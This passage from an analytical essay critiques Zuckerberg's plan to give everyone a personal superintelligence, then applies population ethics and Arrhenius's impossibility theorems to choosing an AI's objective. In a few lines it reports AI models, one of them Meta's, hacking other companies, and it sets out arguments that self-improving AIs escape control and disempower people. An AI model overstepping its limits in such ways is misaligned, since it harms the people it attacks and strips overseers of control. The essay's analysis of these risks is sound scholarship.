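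5. Companies should therefore distribute superintelligence widely and align each person's AI with that person's goals.

Zuckerberg supports the fourth step with thought experiments. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are now. Similarly, if only one person had a superintelligence for hacking, that person could break into almost any system, but if everyone had one, defenders would use theirs to make every system more secure.

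The second step relies on a demanding notion of benevolence. A doctor can't see every patient first, but she can be benevolent to all of them by giving their interests equal weight. People disagree about how to weigh interests, as Zuckerberg could reply, but his own system has to weigh them too. Meta plans to offer free versions and to auction additional computing power, so that capacity goes to "whatever people collectively find most valuable". An auction measures value by willingness to pay, so if Ann offers $500 to have her AI redesign her garden and Bob can afford only $50 for advice on a rare illness, Ann gets the computing power. Brandtzaeg (2026), in *No Zuckerberg, The Future is Not Just For Individuals*, objects that auctions allocate resources by purchasing power, not need. This also weakens the example of the lawyers, because a large company could buy its lawyer far more computing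 power than a tenant could.

Checks and balances work best against harms that people can notice and correct. A higher court can overturn a bad verdict, but Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* points out that Zuckerberg never explains how his framework would handle an engineered pandemic. He does expect defenders to have more computing power than attackers, and he wants governments to control dangerous materials and approve treatments faster. If harmful examples emerge, he would adjust the strategy. With a pandemic, the first example could be too late. Suppose one person in a hundred million wants to start one and has an AI that will help. That is 80 people. If each tries once and defenders stop 99% of attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

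$$1 - 0.99^{80} \approx 55\%.$$

Meta would keep "legal and safety boundaries" on what its agents do, and agents that refuse to help might stop most of the 80. But people would then be safe because of a restriction Meta imposes, not because of a balance of power.

Another problem, which Zuckerberg himself raises, is that an AI that improves itself might get a hundred times as much intelligence out of the same hardware. A lab with 1% of the world's computing power would then have slightly more effective capacity than everyone else combined, and labs that don't let their AIs improve themselves would fall behind. His solution is for Meta and like-minded companies to build enough capacity to stay competitive in self-improvement while still devoting the significant majority of it to people's own goals. That preserves the balance only if several labs make the same breakthroughs at about the same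 time, since even 99% of the hardware would not make up for a hundredfold disadvantage.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, doubts that people would be directing these systems at all. In *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, Chan and Ortutay (2026) report that the institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, responded to the essay by asking why Meta thinks anyone could control "something exponentially smarter, faster, and more capable". He called Meta's path one of "human replacement and disempowerment" and urged governments to facilitate a pause and steer development towards controllable tools. G20 Interfaith Forum's *Keep the Future Human* reports a talk in which Aguirre argued that controlled AI may give people power, but that superintelligence tends to absorb it. He thinks having many AIs doesn't help, because weak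 ones can rapidly improve themselves into stronger and less controllable ones. The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) describes the replacement he fears, in which AI takes over from humans as creators, counsellors, caregivers and companions, and then in most jobs and decision-making roles.

If Aguirre is right, giving everyone a superintelligence doesn't give everyone power, and Meta's argument fails at the fourth step. Chan and Ortutay report that AI models, including one of Meta's, had recently hacked other companies on at least three occasions. These incidents show that companies can't reliably control today's systems, though not that control is impossible. But Zuckerberg's answer is weak. He argues that people won't adopt agents they don't trust, so by the time billions use and scrutinise them, companies will have solved alignment with individuals' interests.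 But billions of people already use Meta's products, and according to Brandtzaeg, a jury in New Mexico found that the company had misled users about the safety of its platforms. A judge later ordered it to pay $567 million for a fund to address the harms.

Other critics share Zuckerberg's fear of concentrated power but doubt that his plan would prevent it. Fight for the Future (2026), a digital rights group that has campaigned against Meta's business model, agrees with him about open-source AI and decentralisation, but its senior policy counsel, Matt Lane, said that if everyone used systems designed by Meta, only Meta would benefit, even if the systems were fully open-source. Brandtzaeg adds that the companies that control the data centres would still decide which models exist, how they behave and what they cost. Zuckerberg also says he shouldn't be the sole decision-maker, and Meta is giving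 its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models, which reduces his power but doesn't give any to users.

### Direct and social alignment

Brandtzaeg's broader complaint is that what helps an individual may not sustain a society. Korinek and Balwit (2022) put this more exactly in *Aligned with Whom?*. An AI has *direct alignment* if it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, regardless of how it affects anyone else. It has *social alignment* if its goals are consistent with society's, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. The two differ when there are externalities, which are effects on people who haven't agreed to them and aren't compensated.

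In one of their examples, Mark builds a system to maximise engagement on a social network, and it increases political polarisation. If this dismays Mark, direct alignment has failed, because he gave the system too narrow a goal. If he finds out and doesn't change course, the system is doing what he wants and only social alignment has failed. Meta's definition of alignment amounts to direct alignment within legal and safety boundaries.

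When Meta's first essay appeared, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, pointed out a likely consequence of giving everyone a personal superintelligence: business owners "will personally choose to automate others' work, if they can" (quoted in Transformer's *Does Zuck believe in superintelligence?*). Futurism quotes him adding that providers with strict rules against this would lose out to providers without them. Zuckerberg replies in the 2026 essay that computing power will always be limited, and that inventing valuable new things will often be a better use of it than automating existing jobs. He may be right about the total number of jobs, but an owner whose AI serves only the owner will compare wages with the price of computing power without counting the worker's loss.

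Direct alignment can even leave every operator worse off. In the superintelligent lawyers example, suppose Ann and Bob are disputing $100,000. Each has an AI that aims only to maximise its owner's money. Each AI can prepare a basic case at no cost, or spend $30,000 of its owner's money on computing power for an exhaustive one. If both sides prepare equally well, each has an even chance of winning. If only one side prepares an exhaustive case, it wins 90% of the time. The table shows each person's expected final amount in thousands of dollars, with Ann's first.

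| | Bob's AI: basic | Bob's AI: exhaustive |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann's AI: basic** | 50, 50 | 10, 60 |
| **Ann's AI: exhaustive** | 60, 10 | 20, 20 |

If Bob's AI prepares a basic case, Ann's AI gets her 60 instead of 50 by spending the money on an exhaustive one. If Bob's AI prepares an exhaustive case, spending the money gets her 20 instead of 10. Ann's AI should therefore spend the money whatever Bob's AI does, and the same reasoning applies to Bob's. Both people end up with 20 when both could have had 50, because each has paid for an exhaustive case and has the same chance of winning as if neither had. This happens even though each AI has served its owner perfectly and power is evenly balanced, as Zuckerberg hoped.

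More generally, let $P$ be the amount in dispute, $c$ the cost of an exhaustive case and $q$ the chance of winning for a side that is alone in preparing one. Each AI does better by spending the money whenever

$$\left(q - \tfrac12\right)P > c.$$

Here the left side is 40 and the right side is 30. A court fee of $15,000 for exhaustive cases would raise the right side to 45, so neither AI would prepare an exhaustive case and nobody would pay the fee. Korinek and Balwit recommend taxes of this kind for activities that cause some harm but don't deserve a ban. They also want some norms to apply directly to AI systems, because operators may ignore the norms imposed on them or fail to make their AIs comply.

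Superintelligent lawyers might not need a fee, because they could negotiate a binding agreement to prepare only basic cases. This is probably the best reply on Meta's behalf. But the agreement would work only if each AI could check what the other was doing and neither could back out. It would also protect only the people whose AIs took part. Two landlords' AIs, for example, could just as easily agree to raise their tenants' rent.

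Social alignment requires less than the single benevolent superintelligence that Zuckerberg considers impossible. Korinek and Balwit accept that there is no general way to turn everyone's preferences into one complete ranking. They call an AI socially aligned if its choices don't contradict the rankings on which people generally agree. These rankings leave gaps, as Eckersley's partial rankings do. In some of the gaps, people agree that individuals should be free to choose for themselves, so a personal AI can do what its owner wants. Larger groups tend to agree on less, so the standard for all of humanity would contain few requirements. Korinek and Balwit's examples of such requirements include basic safety measures to avoid extinction and human involvement in the most momentous decisions of autonomous weapons.

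### Extinction and the use of space

Agreement that extinction is bad doesn't prevent it if everyone decides separately which risks to take. Suppose Ann's AI finds an experiment that would add a healthy year to her life but has a one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone. If she would otherwise live another forty years, the risk costs her about 1.3 seconds of expected life. An AI that served only her interests would go ahead, even though the experiment means eight expected deaths among the eight billion people alive now. If everyone's AI does something similar, the chance that humanity survives is

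$$\left(1 - 10^{-9}\right)^{8 \times 10^9} \approx e^{-8},$$

or about one in 3,000. Ann's AI can foresee this, but holding back would hardly improve her chances while the other experiments go ahead. Separate universes wouldn't help, because they all run on machines in the same physical world. Someone would have to be able to stop all the experiments, and whoever could do that would have much of the central power that Meta wants to avoid.

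People don't even agree on what space should be used for. Ann may want distant galaxies left untouched, while Bob wants to turn them into hedonium. A simulated universe can show Ann an untouched sky, but a real galaxy can't be both left alone and converted. Yampolskiy cites an estimate by Bostrom that the energy in our galactic supercluster could support trillions of simulated universes. With that much energy, people would have little reason to fight over their own comfort, but Ann and Bob would still disagree about what to do with the rest. Giving everyone an equal share to use as they like would itself be a collective decision, and it would have to include or exclude people who are not yet born and have no AI to bargain for them. If people don't decide together, the owners of the first AIs to reach the galaxies may decide for everyone.

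## Whose welfare counts when an AI can create people

A superintelligence could decide whether future people exist, as well as how much of space they get. The aggregation rules for Ann, Bob and Cleo don't cover that decision, because they rank outcomes for a fixed group. An AI could enlarge the group quickly by creating digital minds, which run on computers and could have welfare of their own. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a collection of expert forecasts, includes a scenario in which people "rapidly and unreflectively" create a million of them within five years of the first. If those minds have a drive to procreate, their number passes a billion a couple of years later.

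Suppose an AI looks after ten people and has three options:

- A: The ten live at welfare 100, and the AI creates nobody.
- B: The ten live at 90, and the AI creates 1,000 new people at 10.
- C: The ten die early, with a lifetime welfare of 20 each, and the AI uses the resources this frees for 100 new people at 95.

We can't use the Pareto principle to choose between them. The ten do best in A, but B is better for the thousand only if existing can be better for someone than never existing, and philosophers disagree about whether it can.

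### Five population views

The total view adds up everyone's welfare, and the average view divides that sum by the number of people, $n(x)$. Critical-level views instead subtract a fixed critical level, $\alpha$, from the sum for each person, so a new life improves the outcome only if its welfare is above $\alpha$.

$$V_{\text{total}}(x) = \sum_i w_i(x) \qquad V_{\text{avg}}(x) = \frac{1}{n(x)}\sum_i w_i(x) \qquad V_{\text{crit}}(x) = \sum_i \left(w_i(x) - \alpha\right)$$

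In *Population axiology*, Greaves describes variable-value views as compromises between total and average welfare. They multiply average welfare by a function of population size that rises steeply at first and then levels off. One such function is $g(n) = kn/(n+k)$, which is close to $n$ in small populations and never exceeds $k$. Person-affecting views hold that an outcome can be better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people. The simplest version counts only people who already exist, which here means the original ten.

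| View | A | B | C | Best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 10,900 | 9,700 | B, C, A |
| Average | 100 | 10.8 | 88.2 | A, C, B |
| Critical level of 15 | 850 | −4,250 | 8,050 | C, A, B |
| Variable value, $k = 100$ | 909 | 982 | 4,619 | C, B, A |
| Existing people only | 1,000 | 900 | 200 | A, B, C |

A is best on both the average view and the existing-people view, but for unrelated reasons. On the average view, letting the ten die early is not objectionable in itself. If the new people in C had 115 each instead of 95, C's average would be about 106, and C would be best on that view.

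Which option ranks highest also depends heavily on the parameters the designer chooses. C ranks highest at any critical level between about 1.3 and 87, B at a lower one and A at a higher one. Under the variable-value view, A ranks highest if $k$ is 1, C if $k$ is 100 and B if $k$ is 10,000. The idea of a compromise gives a designer no basis for choosing $k$.

### Counting only existing people

*The Welfare Economics of Population* (Broome 1996) starts from the intuition that adding people has no value if it doesn't benefit those already living. Jan Narveson's slogan for this is that we are "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". On this view A is the right choice, and it leaves no one out, because the thousand people in B never come to exist. *Person-affecting utilitarianism* adds a version of the replaceability objection, that impersonal views treat persons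 as "mere containers of impersonal good", and an AI that picks C would actually replace the ten people.

This intuition is surprisingly hard to turn into a ranking. Suppose "neutral" means that a world with an extra person, Dora, is exactly as good as the same world without her. Then the world without her is as good as one where her welfare is 5, and also as good as one where it is 100. Those two worlds must then be equally good, but the second is better. Greaves credits this argument to Broome.

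Another approach is to restrict whose welfare counts. Presentism counts only people who exist now. On this view, once everyone now alive has died, filling a planet with blissful lives is no better than filling it with hellish ones. Worse, a presentist AI would torment a million new minds if doing so slightly benefited the ten. Its objective would also change over time, because the thousand people in B would start to count once the AI had created them. An AI that cares only about the ten can foresee this change and has the usual reason to prevent it. A designer would have to decide in advance whether "existing people" means a fixed list of people or whoever is alive at the time.

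Necessitarianism counts only the people who will exist whichever option the AI chooses. If the AI must create Dora with a welfare level of either 5 or 100, she counts, and it will choose 100. But if it could also not create her, she no longer counts, and it will choose 5 if that saves someone who does count the slightest trouble. A superintelligence would almost always have the option of not creating her. Actualism counts only the people who actually exist, now or later, so how the options rank depends on which one the AI chooses. If it creates people with mediocre lives instead of different people with wonderful ones, only the people with mediocre lives count, and its choice looks correct.

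All these views struggle with the *non-identity problem*, which Derek Parfit made famous. A child conceived a month later would be a different child. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* explains that environmentally reckless policies therefore very probably don't make particular future people worse off, because entirely different people would exist under responsible policies. The problem is more direct with digital minds. Suppose an AI has one spare computer and can run either a mind with welfare of 40 or a different mind with welfare of 95. Running the second is clearly better, yet if the AI runs the first, no one is worse off than they would have been, because the first mind would otherwise not exist and the second never does.

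Parfit (2017), in *Future people, the non-identity problem, and person-affecting principles*, replies with "wide" person-affecting principles, which recognise existential benefits, meaning that someone with a good life benefits from it even if they would otherwise never have existed. The mind at 95 would therefore receive a larger benefit than the mind at 40. This solves the problem, but it also means that the thousand people in B each receive a benefit. *Population Ethics*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, notes that such a view could easily coincide with the total view.

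### Happy and miserable lives

Most people who are neutral about creating happy people are not neutral about creating miserable ones. Pummer's *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem* describes what he calls the Procreation Asymmetry: we are not morally required to create people because they would be happy, but we are required not to create people who would be miserable. Many people find both claims plausible, and the second is an important protection when an AI could create billions of minds.

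A strict asymmetry has an awkward consequence, though. Suppose an AI could found a colony of a million people, all with excellent lives except one, whose rare disease would make life not worth living. If the good lives count for nothing, the one bad life is reason enough not to found the colony. Nearly every large population includes someone whose life is not worth living, so the AI would have a standing reason to prevent future generations, including human ones. Only the interests of people already alive, such as their wish to have children, would weigh against doing so.

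The usual reply is that adding happy people makes an outcome neither better nor worse nor exactly as good, so the colony and the empty planet can't be ranked. The AI would no longer have to prefer the empty planet, but it would have no reason to prefer the colony either, which *Population Ethics* considers nearly as bad. A milder asymmetry gives happy lives some weight and miserable lives more. If suffering counted ten times as much as happiness, the AI would found the colony, which seems right. But any view that gives a fixed weight to possible happy people can favour sacrificing the original ten to create enough happy people.

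### The Repugnant Conclusion

The total view has the opposite problem. However good the lives in a population are, the total view ranks some larger population higher, even though every life in it is barely worth living. Parfit called this the *Repugnant Conclusion*. *Eigenism* (Hendrycks, 2026) applies it to AIs by comparing a billion humans with joyful lives to a hundred trillion AIs that only just prefer to be switched on. If each human has a welfare of 100, the AIs have the higher total as long as each has a welfare above 0.001.

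An AI that followed the total view wouldn't necessarily create a huge population of minds with lives barely worth living. With limited resources, it would create whichever minds produce the most welfare per unit of computing power. If a mind with a welfare level of 1 needs one unit and a mind with a welfare level of 100 needs fifty, the happier mind produces twice as much welfare per unit. Nobody knows how much computing power such minds would actually need.

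Defenders of the total view also say that intuitions about the Repugnant Conclusion are unreliable. People can't picture a hundred trillion of anything, and they may imagine a life barely worth living as a bad one, although by definition the person living it has reason to be glad of it. A more serious reply is that the conclusion follows from premises that many opponents of the total view accept. Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox starts with ten happy people, each with welfare of 100. Adding ten more at 60, without affecting the first ten, hardly seems to make things worse, since the newcomers have good lives and harm nobody. Moving all twenty to 81 then seems better, because it raises both the total and the average and removes the inequality. If both judgments are right, twenty people at 81 are better than ten at 100. If the AI repeats these two steps in the same proportions, then after 22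 rounds it has about 42 million people, each with welfare just below 1.

Blocking this argument requires rejecting one of its steps. The average view rejects the first, because adding people at 60 lowers the average, and critical-level views reject it if the newcomers fall below the critical level. Both views then imply the *Sadistic Conclusion*, that adding people whose lives are worse than nothing can be better than adding people with good lives. If ten people live at 100, adding one person at −10 lowers the average to 90, while adding a hundred people at 50 lowers it to about 55. With a critical level of 15, adding one person at −10 subtracts 25 from the value of the outcome, while adding six people at 10 subtracts 30. Lowering the critical level makes this less troubling but brings back something close to the Repugnant Conclusion, with enormous numbers of people living just above that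 level. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) therefore calls a high critical level a "double-edged sword".

Hendrycks tries to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion in another way. He multiplies each being's welfare by its connectedness to the community making the choice, which depends on how much of that community's history, projects and relationships the being carries. If many beings carry the same information, they divide the credit for it. A hundred trillion generic AIs would therefore add very little. But the multiplication also applies to suffering, so a hundred trillion generic AIs in agony would count for very little too, which is a serious objection to this approach.

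### Arrhenius's impossibility theorem

Thomas, in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, sets out six theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, each of which proves that some set of plausible conditions can't all be true. One of the simplest, which Eckersley discusses in connection with AI, has four conditions:

1. *Quality*: There is at least one perfectly equal population with very high welfare that is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare, whatever its size.
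2. *Dominance addition*: Raising everyone's welfare and adding people with positive welfare doesn't make a population worse.
3. *Inequality aversion*: If some people are well off and a large enough group is much worse off, it is at least as good for all of them to have the same welfare at a given level in between.
4. *Egalitarian dominance*: If two populations are the same size and each is perfectly equal, the one with higher welfare is better.

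Let the population that satisfies the first condition be ten people at 100, and write $10[100]$ for it. The symbol $\preceq$ means that the population on the right is at least as good as the one on the left, and $\prec$ means that it is better. The conditions then form a cycle:

$$10[100] \preceq 10[101] + 1000[1] \preceq 1010[2] \prec 1010[3] \preceq 10[100]$$

The first comparison follows from dominance addition, since the ten gain and the newcomers have positive welfare. The second follows from inequality aversion, which guarantees only that some number of newcomers is large enough; 1,000 stands in for that number. The third follows from egalitarian dominance and the last from quality. Together, the comparisons imply that a population of ten people at 100 is better than itself, which is impossible, so no ranking can satisfy all four conditions.

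Each population view gives up one of these conditions. The total view rejects quality. The average, variable-value and critical-level views reject dominance addition. Counting only existing people means rejecting egalitarian dominance when everyone in both populations is yet to exist. Fewer views reject inequality aversion. Theodore Sider described one, without endorsing it, that gives the best-off person the most weight and each worse-off person less. It implies that moving 40 units from someone at 100 to someone at 20 makes things worse. Thomas notes that inequality aversion is plausible partly because of the assumption that a series of small steps, each worth about a gram of chocolate, connects the best lives to the worst. Someone who thinks that no number of slight gains can match the loss of an excellent life could therefore reject inequality aversion.

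A designer has to reject at least one condition, and quality may look like the easiest to give up. Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, note that formal arguments prove one can't avoid the Repugnant Conclusion without rejecting some other principle. According to Greaves, accepting the Repugnant Conclusion and its close relatives avoids all the existing impossibility theorems at once.

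Close variants of the Repugnant Conclusion are harder to accept, however. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, describes a *Very Repugnant Conclusion*, in which the larger population also contains people in terrible suffering. On the total view, ten people at −100 together with 2,001 people at 1 are better than ten people at 100, by a total of 1,001 to 1,000. Arrhenius then proves a theorem with a condition that rules this out. The theorem also replaces dominance addition with a very weak condition, which requires only that there is some number of sufficiently awful lives such that adding them is never better than adding people with positive welfare. Critical-level views violate even this, because adding enough people with positive welfare below the critical level is worse than adding any fixed number of awful lives. Thomas found a mistake in the theorem's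 proof, but also proved a corrected version with a slightly weaker conclusion.

There are other ways to avoid the impossibility theorems, but they have drawbacks too. One is to deny that "better than" is transitive, that is, that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, X must be better than Z. But Arrhenius's *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity* shows how to prove the theorems without this assumption. Most of the theorems that involve suffering lives also require, in some form, that a satisfactory theory allow some people's happiness to counterbalance the suffering of others. Knutsson rejects this requirement. A designer who agrees with him avoids those theorems, but the AI could then let a single miserable life outweigh a colony of flourishing ones.

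### Keeping the objective uncertain

Eckersley opposes complete rankings because of these theorems. Learning the ranking from people doesn't help, because supervisors who find all four conditions compelling will express circular preferences, and any complete ranking has to contradict some of those preferences. Mixing total and average welfare at a fixed rate doesn't work either, because a rate that looks sensible for the present population may give the average almost no influence once technology allows a much larger population. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible for a designer to escape the theorems by rejecting one of the conditions while philosophers and the public disagree about which one to reject.

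The alternative is to build the uncertainty into the objective, for example by leaving some pairs of outcomes unranked. At least two pairs in the cycle have to be unranked. If the AI accepted the first three links, it would follow that 1,010 people at 3 are better than ten at 100, so it could not leave that pair unranked.

Critical-range views, for example, produce rankings with gaps. They use a range of critical levels instead of one, and an outcome is better than another only if it is better at every level in the range. With a range from 0 to 15, C is better than A, but B can't be ranked against either. The AI could rule out only A, the option that the ten would want.

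The other form gives each possible ranking a probability. Every complete ranking breaks at least one of the four conditions, so the probabilities of breaking them must add up to at least 1, and at least one condition must have a 25% or greater chance of being broken. An AI therefore cannot consistently be 90% confident in each of the four. For a cycle of $n$ conditions, the 25% minimum becomes $1/n$.

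Eckersley hopes that uncertainty will also make AIs safer. He conjectures that powerful agents whose objectives are certain and open-ended will almost always try to disempower others, while agents with uncertain objectives won't, unless those others probably threaten a wide range of objectives. He proves neither conjecture, and uncertainty about population ethics can have the opposite effect. In *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, Greaves and Ord show that agents who weight each view's evaluation by how likely the view is to be correct increasingly choose the options ranked highest by the total and critical-level views as the number of lives at stake grows, even if they think those views are unlikely.

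Suppose the AI is 95% confident that only the existing ten count and 5% confident in the total view. The ten would have 100 fewer units of welfare in total under B than under A, which the AI multiplies by 0.95 to get a weighted loss of 95. On the total view, B is better by 9,900 units, which it multiplies by 0.05 to get a weighted gain of 495. The gain is larger, so the AI chooses B, as it would with any confidence in the total view above 1%. This assumes that a unit of value means the same thing in both views, which is debatable. An AI that used one of Eckersley's other rules, such as taking the option most likely to be best and asking a human if the margin is small, would choose A. The two AIs choose differently despite having the same uncertainty, so the designer also has to choose a rule for acting on it, and that choice is as contentious as the choice between the views.

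Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety*, reply that the impossibility theorems don't apply if the ranking includes the mental states of the people making it. Present people find the Repugnant Conclusion repugnant, and the total view omits that reaction because it counts only the welfare of the people in each outcome. They also want to rank changes instead of final outcomes. A vast population with low welfare might be horrified by a policy leading to a small, happy one, because the change could involve genocide.

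This avoids the theorems as stated, because they compare populations with everything else held equal, and it is sensible for an AI to consider how an outcome comes about. But an AI still has to choose between several futures now, and if present people's reactions to those futures form a cycle, recording the reactions doesn't remove the cycle. The ranking would also depend on whose reactions count. Future people can't react yet, so the method favours those alive today, and a superintelligence could change the ranking by creating minds that welcome the Repugnant Conclusion.

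### When the future outweighs the present

The total view behaves much like an end-state objective when the future is large. To see whether the average and critical-level views do too, let $P$ people be alive now with average welfare $p$, and let $F$ people live later with average welfare $f$. The two formulas become

$$ V_{\text{avg}} = \frac{Pp + Ff}{P + F} \qquad V_{\text{crit}} = P(p - \alpha) + F(f - \alpha).$$

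For simplicity, the formulas leave out people who have already died. As $F$ grows, the second term of the critical-level formula outweighs the first. If the welfare of future lives is above the critical level, the AI will behave much as it would on the total view. If it is below, the AI has an equally strong reason to prevent those lives.

The average approaches $f$, so the welfare of people alive today hardly affects it. The average view therefore matches an end-state objective even more closely than the total view does, because it depends almost entirely on how good life is in the civilisation that lasts. But it gives the AI no reason to make that civilisation larger, and it favours ending civilisation with the present generation if later lives would be worse than present ones. Variable-value views have much the same implications when populations are large.

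Including people the AI can't affect, such as past generations, changes the average view's verdicts. If $M$ such people have average welfare $b$, adding $n$ people with average welfare $w$ changes the overall average by

$$\frac{n(w - b)}{M + n}.$$

When $M$ is much larger than $n$, this is roughly proportional to $n(w-b)$, as in a critical-level view with a critical level of $b$. With a million past people at an average of 5, the average view switches from A to C. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) proves that many non-additive views come to agree with some additive view in this way. An AI that followed one of them would then have reason to care about the size of the future as well as its quality.

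If the AI counts only existing people, its objective remains one of individual welfare, however large $F$ becomes. The strict asymmetry turns this into a one-sided end-state objective, under which the AI tries to prevent futures that contain misery but does not count an empty future as a loss. Parfit's wide principles count the benefits to future people, so they move the objective back towards the total view.

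Parfit imagines that people discover a treatment that lets them live for a thousand years but leaves them unable to have children. Everyone takes it, and human history ends when they die. Suppose that there are eight billion people, that they would otherwise live to eighty, and that each year of life is worth one unit of welfare. An AI that counts only existing people would recommend the treatment. So would one that follows the average view, unless later generations would themselves live for more than a thousand years. On the total view, the benefit of the treatment is 920 extra years for each person. A steady population of eight billion would produce the same amount of welfare in 920 years, so an AI that follows the total view would recommend against the treatment if humanity would otherwise last longer than that.

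## What a best final state would contain

A designer who gives an AI an end-state objective could simply list what civilisation should consist of once it has settled down, and leave the AI to bring that about. Such a list would govern far more lives than have ever existed.

### How many lives the stars could support

In a paper on the cost of delaying space colonisation, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He assumes that it has about $10^{13}$ stars. If ten billion biological humans lived around each one, the supercluster would hold

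$$10^{13} \times 10^{10} = 10^{23} \text{ people.}$$

People who run as software need much less. Bostrom uses an estimate that a planet-sized computer powered by one star could perform $10^{42}$ operations per second. He assumes that a human brain performs at most about $10^{17}$, and that simulating its surroundings adds little. The supercluster could then run

$$\frac{10^{13} \times 10^{42}}{10^{17}} = 10^{38} \text{ people.}$$

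If each life lasts about a century, these are also the numbers of lives per century. A century has roughly three billion seconds, so for every second that starlight goes unused, over $10^{13}$ possible biological lives are never lived, or about $10^{29}$ computed ones by Bostrom's rounding.

The exponents are unreliable. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) reports later estimates of $10^{45}$ computed lives per century for the Milky Way alone, ten million times Bostrom's figure for the whole supercluster. Bostrom cared only that the numbers are huge under any of these assumptions, and he used them to compare the value of speed with that of safety. The numbers also raise the question of what these lives should be like.

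### Hedonium

Suppose the AI's answer is "as pleasant as possible". It has resources $R$, and a mind of type $i$ uses $c_i$ of them and produces $h_i$ units of pleasure. If it makes $n_i$ minds of each type, its problem is to

$$\text{maximise } \sum_i n_i h_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i c_i \le R.$$

Moving resources from any other type to the type with the highest ratio $h_i / c_i$ raises the total, so the AI puts all its resources into that type.

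The winning type probably wouldn't be much like a person. In *Science AMA series*, Bostrom describes an AI that leaves out every mental faculty that pleasure doesn't require and perhaps simulates only reward circuitry. If a bare reward circuit needs a thousandth of the computing power of a whole mind and feels just as good, the AI can produce a thousand times as much pleasure with the same computing power by running only the circuits. The result is called hedonium, a word Carl Shulman introduced in 2012, according to EA Forum's *Hedonium*.

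The kind of mind the AI copies depends on its theory of welfare. An AI that maximised desire satisfaction might mass-produce minds whose only desire is that fourteen stars exist, which is already satisfied. An objective-list theory would give better results, since each mind would need knowledge and friends, but the AI would still look for the adequate life that takes the fewest resources and copy it.

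### The monoculture argument

The philosopher William MacAskill thinks the problem with hedonium doesn't come from hedonism. In *The Saturation View*, an April 2026 Forethought draft that grew out of his work with Christian Tarsney, he compares two futures, Variety and Homogeneity. Variety contains a vast number of people with very good lives, who differ widely in body, personality, interests and accomplishments. Homogeneity contains the same number of people, but each is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety.

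MacAskill finds Variety better, but two principles shared by nearly every view in population ethics imply that it is worse. These are the Pareto principle and *anonymity*, under which two outcomes are equally good if they contain the same number of lives at each welfare level. We can see how the argument works in a version of Variety with only three people, at welfare levels 98, 99 and 100.

1. Raise the first two people to 100. Nobody is worse off and two people are better off, so by the Pareto principle the new outcome is better than Variety.
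2. The new outcome contains three lives at 100, and so does Homogeneity. By anonymity they are equally good.
3. Homogeneity is therefore better than Variety.

The argument doesn't rely on claims about pleasure or on adding up welfare. It applies to the total, average and critical-level views, and egalitarians have an extra reason to prefer Homogeneity, because everyone in it is equally well off. Someone who prefers Variety has to give up one of the principles. Anonymity seems the less plausible one, since it ignores everything about a life except its level of welfare.

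MacAskill's most persuasive argument for preferring Variety concerns a single life. Given an extremely long life, most people would rather have many different wonderful experiences than repeat the single best one, even if they were guaranteed never to get bored. He also thinks that the first *David* was worth more than any of its replicas, and that reaching the South Pole for the first time was a greater achievement than reaching it for the thousandth.

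In a comment on MacAskill's (2026) forum summary of *The Saturation View*, Paolo Lammens suspects double-counting. He argues that people can't really imagine never being bored, so they rate Homogeneity lower for a loss of welfare that the example has ruled out. Other readers point out that someone surrounded by copies of herself can't have the friendships that made the original's life so good. If friendship is part of welfare, an AI would have to copy whole communities, and a million copies of an improved Earth sound much less bleak than a million copies of one person. These replies probably explain much of the intuition against Homogeneity. But a galaxy of identical Earths still seems to leave out something that the same resources could have produced.

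### The Saturation View

MacAskill's alternative measures how fully a population covers the range of possible good experiences. Each experience has a *type*, which depends on qualities such as its content, complexity and emotional tone, though not on its welfare level. Similar types lie close together on an imaginary map. An experience adds *intensity*, in proportion to its welfare, to its own place on the map and to places nearby. A saturation function, $\varphi$, then converts the intensity at each place into *illumination*. It is concave, so each extra unit of intensity adds less than the one before, and bounded, so illumination never passes a ceiling. Good and bad experiences have separate tallies, $I^+$ and $I^-$, and the value of a world is

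$$V = \sum_s \varphi(I^+_s) - \sum_s \varphi(I^-_s),$$

where $s$ runs over the places on the map. (The full version uses an integral and lets some regions have higher ceilings than others.)

The draft includes a toy version with a three-by-three map of squares and $\varphi(x) = x/(x+1)$. The central square is for barely good experiences, with welfare below 0.01, which add welfare only to that square. Experiences of the other eight types spread their welfare equally over their own square and every square that touches it. A corner square has three neighbours and a side square has five.

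Suppose each of the eight outer types has one being with a welfare of 12. A being in a corner adds 3 to each of four squares, and a being on a side adds 2 to each of six. A corner square therefore gets 3 from its own being and 2 from each of the two beings on adjacent sides, for a total of 7.

| Squares | Intensity of each | Illumination of each |
|---|---|---|
| Four corners | 7 | 0.875 |
| Four sides | 12 | 0.923 |
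| Centre | 20 | 0.952 |

The illumination adds up to a value of 8.14. If eight copies of a single side type, each with a welfare of 15, replace the eight beings, total welfare rises from 96 to 120 but falls on only six squares. Each of those squares has an intensity of 20, the other three stay dark, and the value drops to 5.71. Adding more copies can never raise the value to 6, whereas a varied population can bring it arbitrarily close to 9. The value of a population of barely good experiences stays below 1 however large the population is, so the view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion.

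MacAskill wants each experience to reach only a tiny area of a realistic map, and $\varphi$ to stay almost linear until there are huge numbers of near-copies. A second blissful life identical to the first would then be worth almost as much as the first. For populations like today's, the ranking would be almost the same as the total view's.

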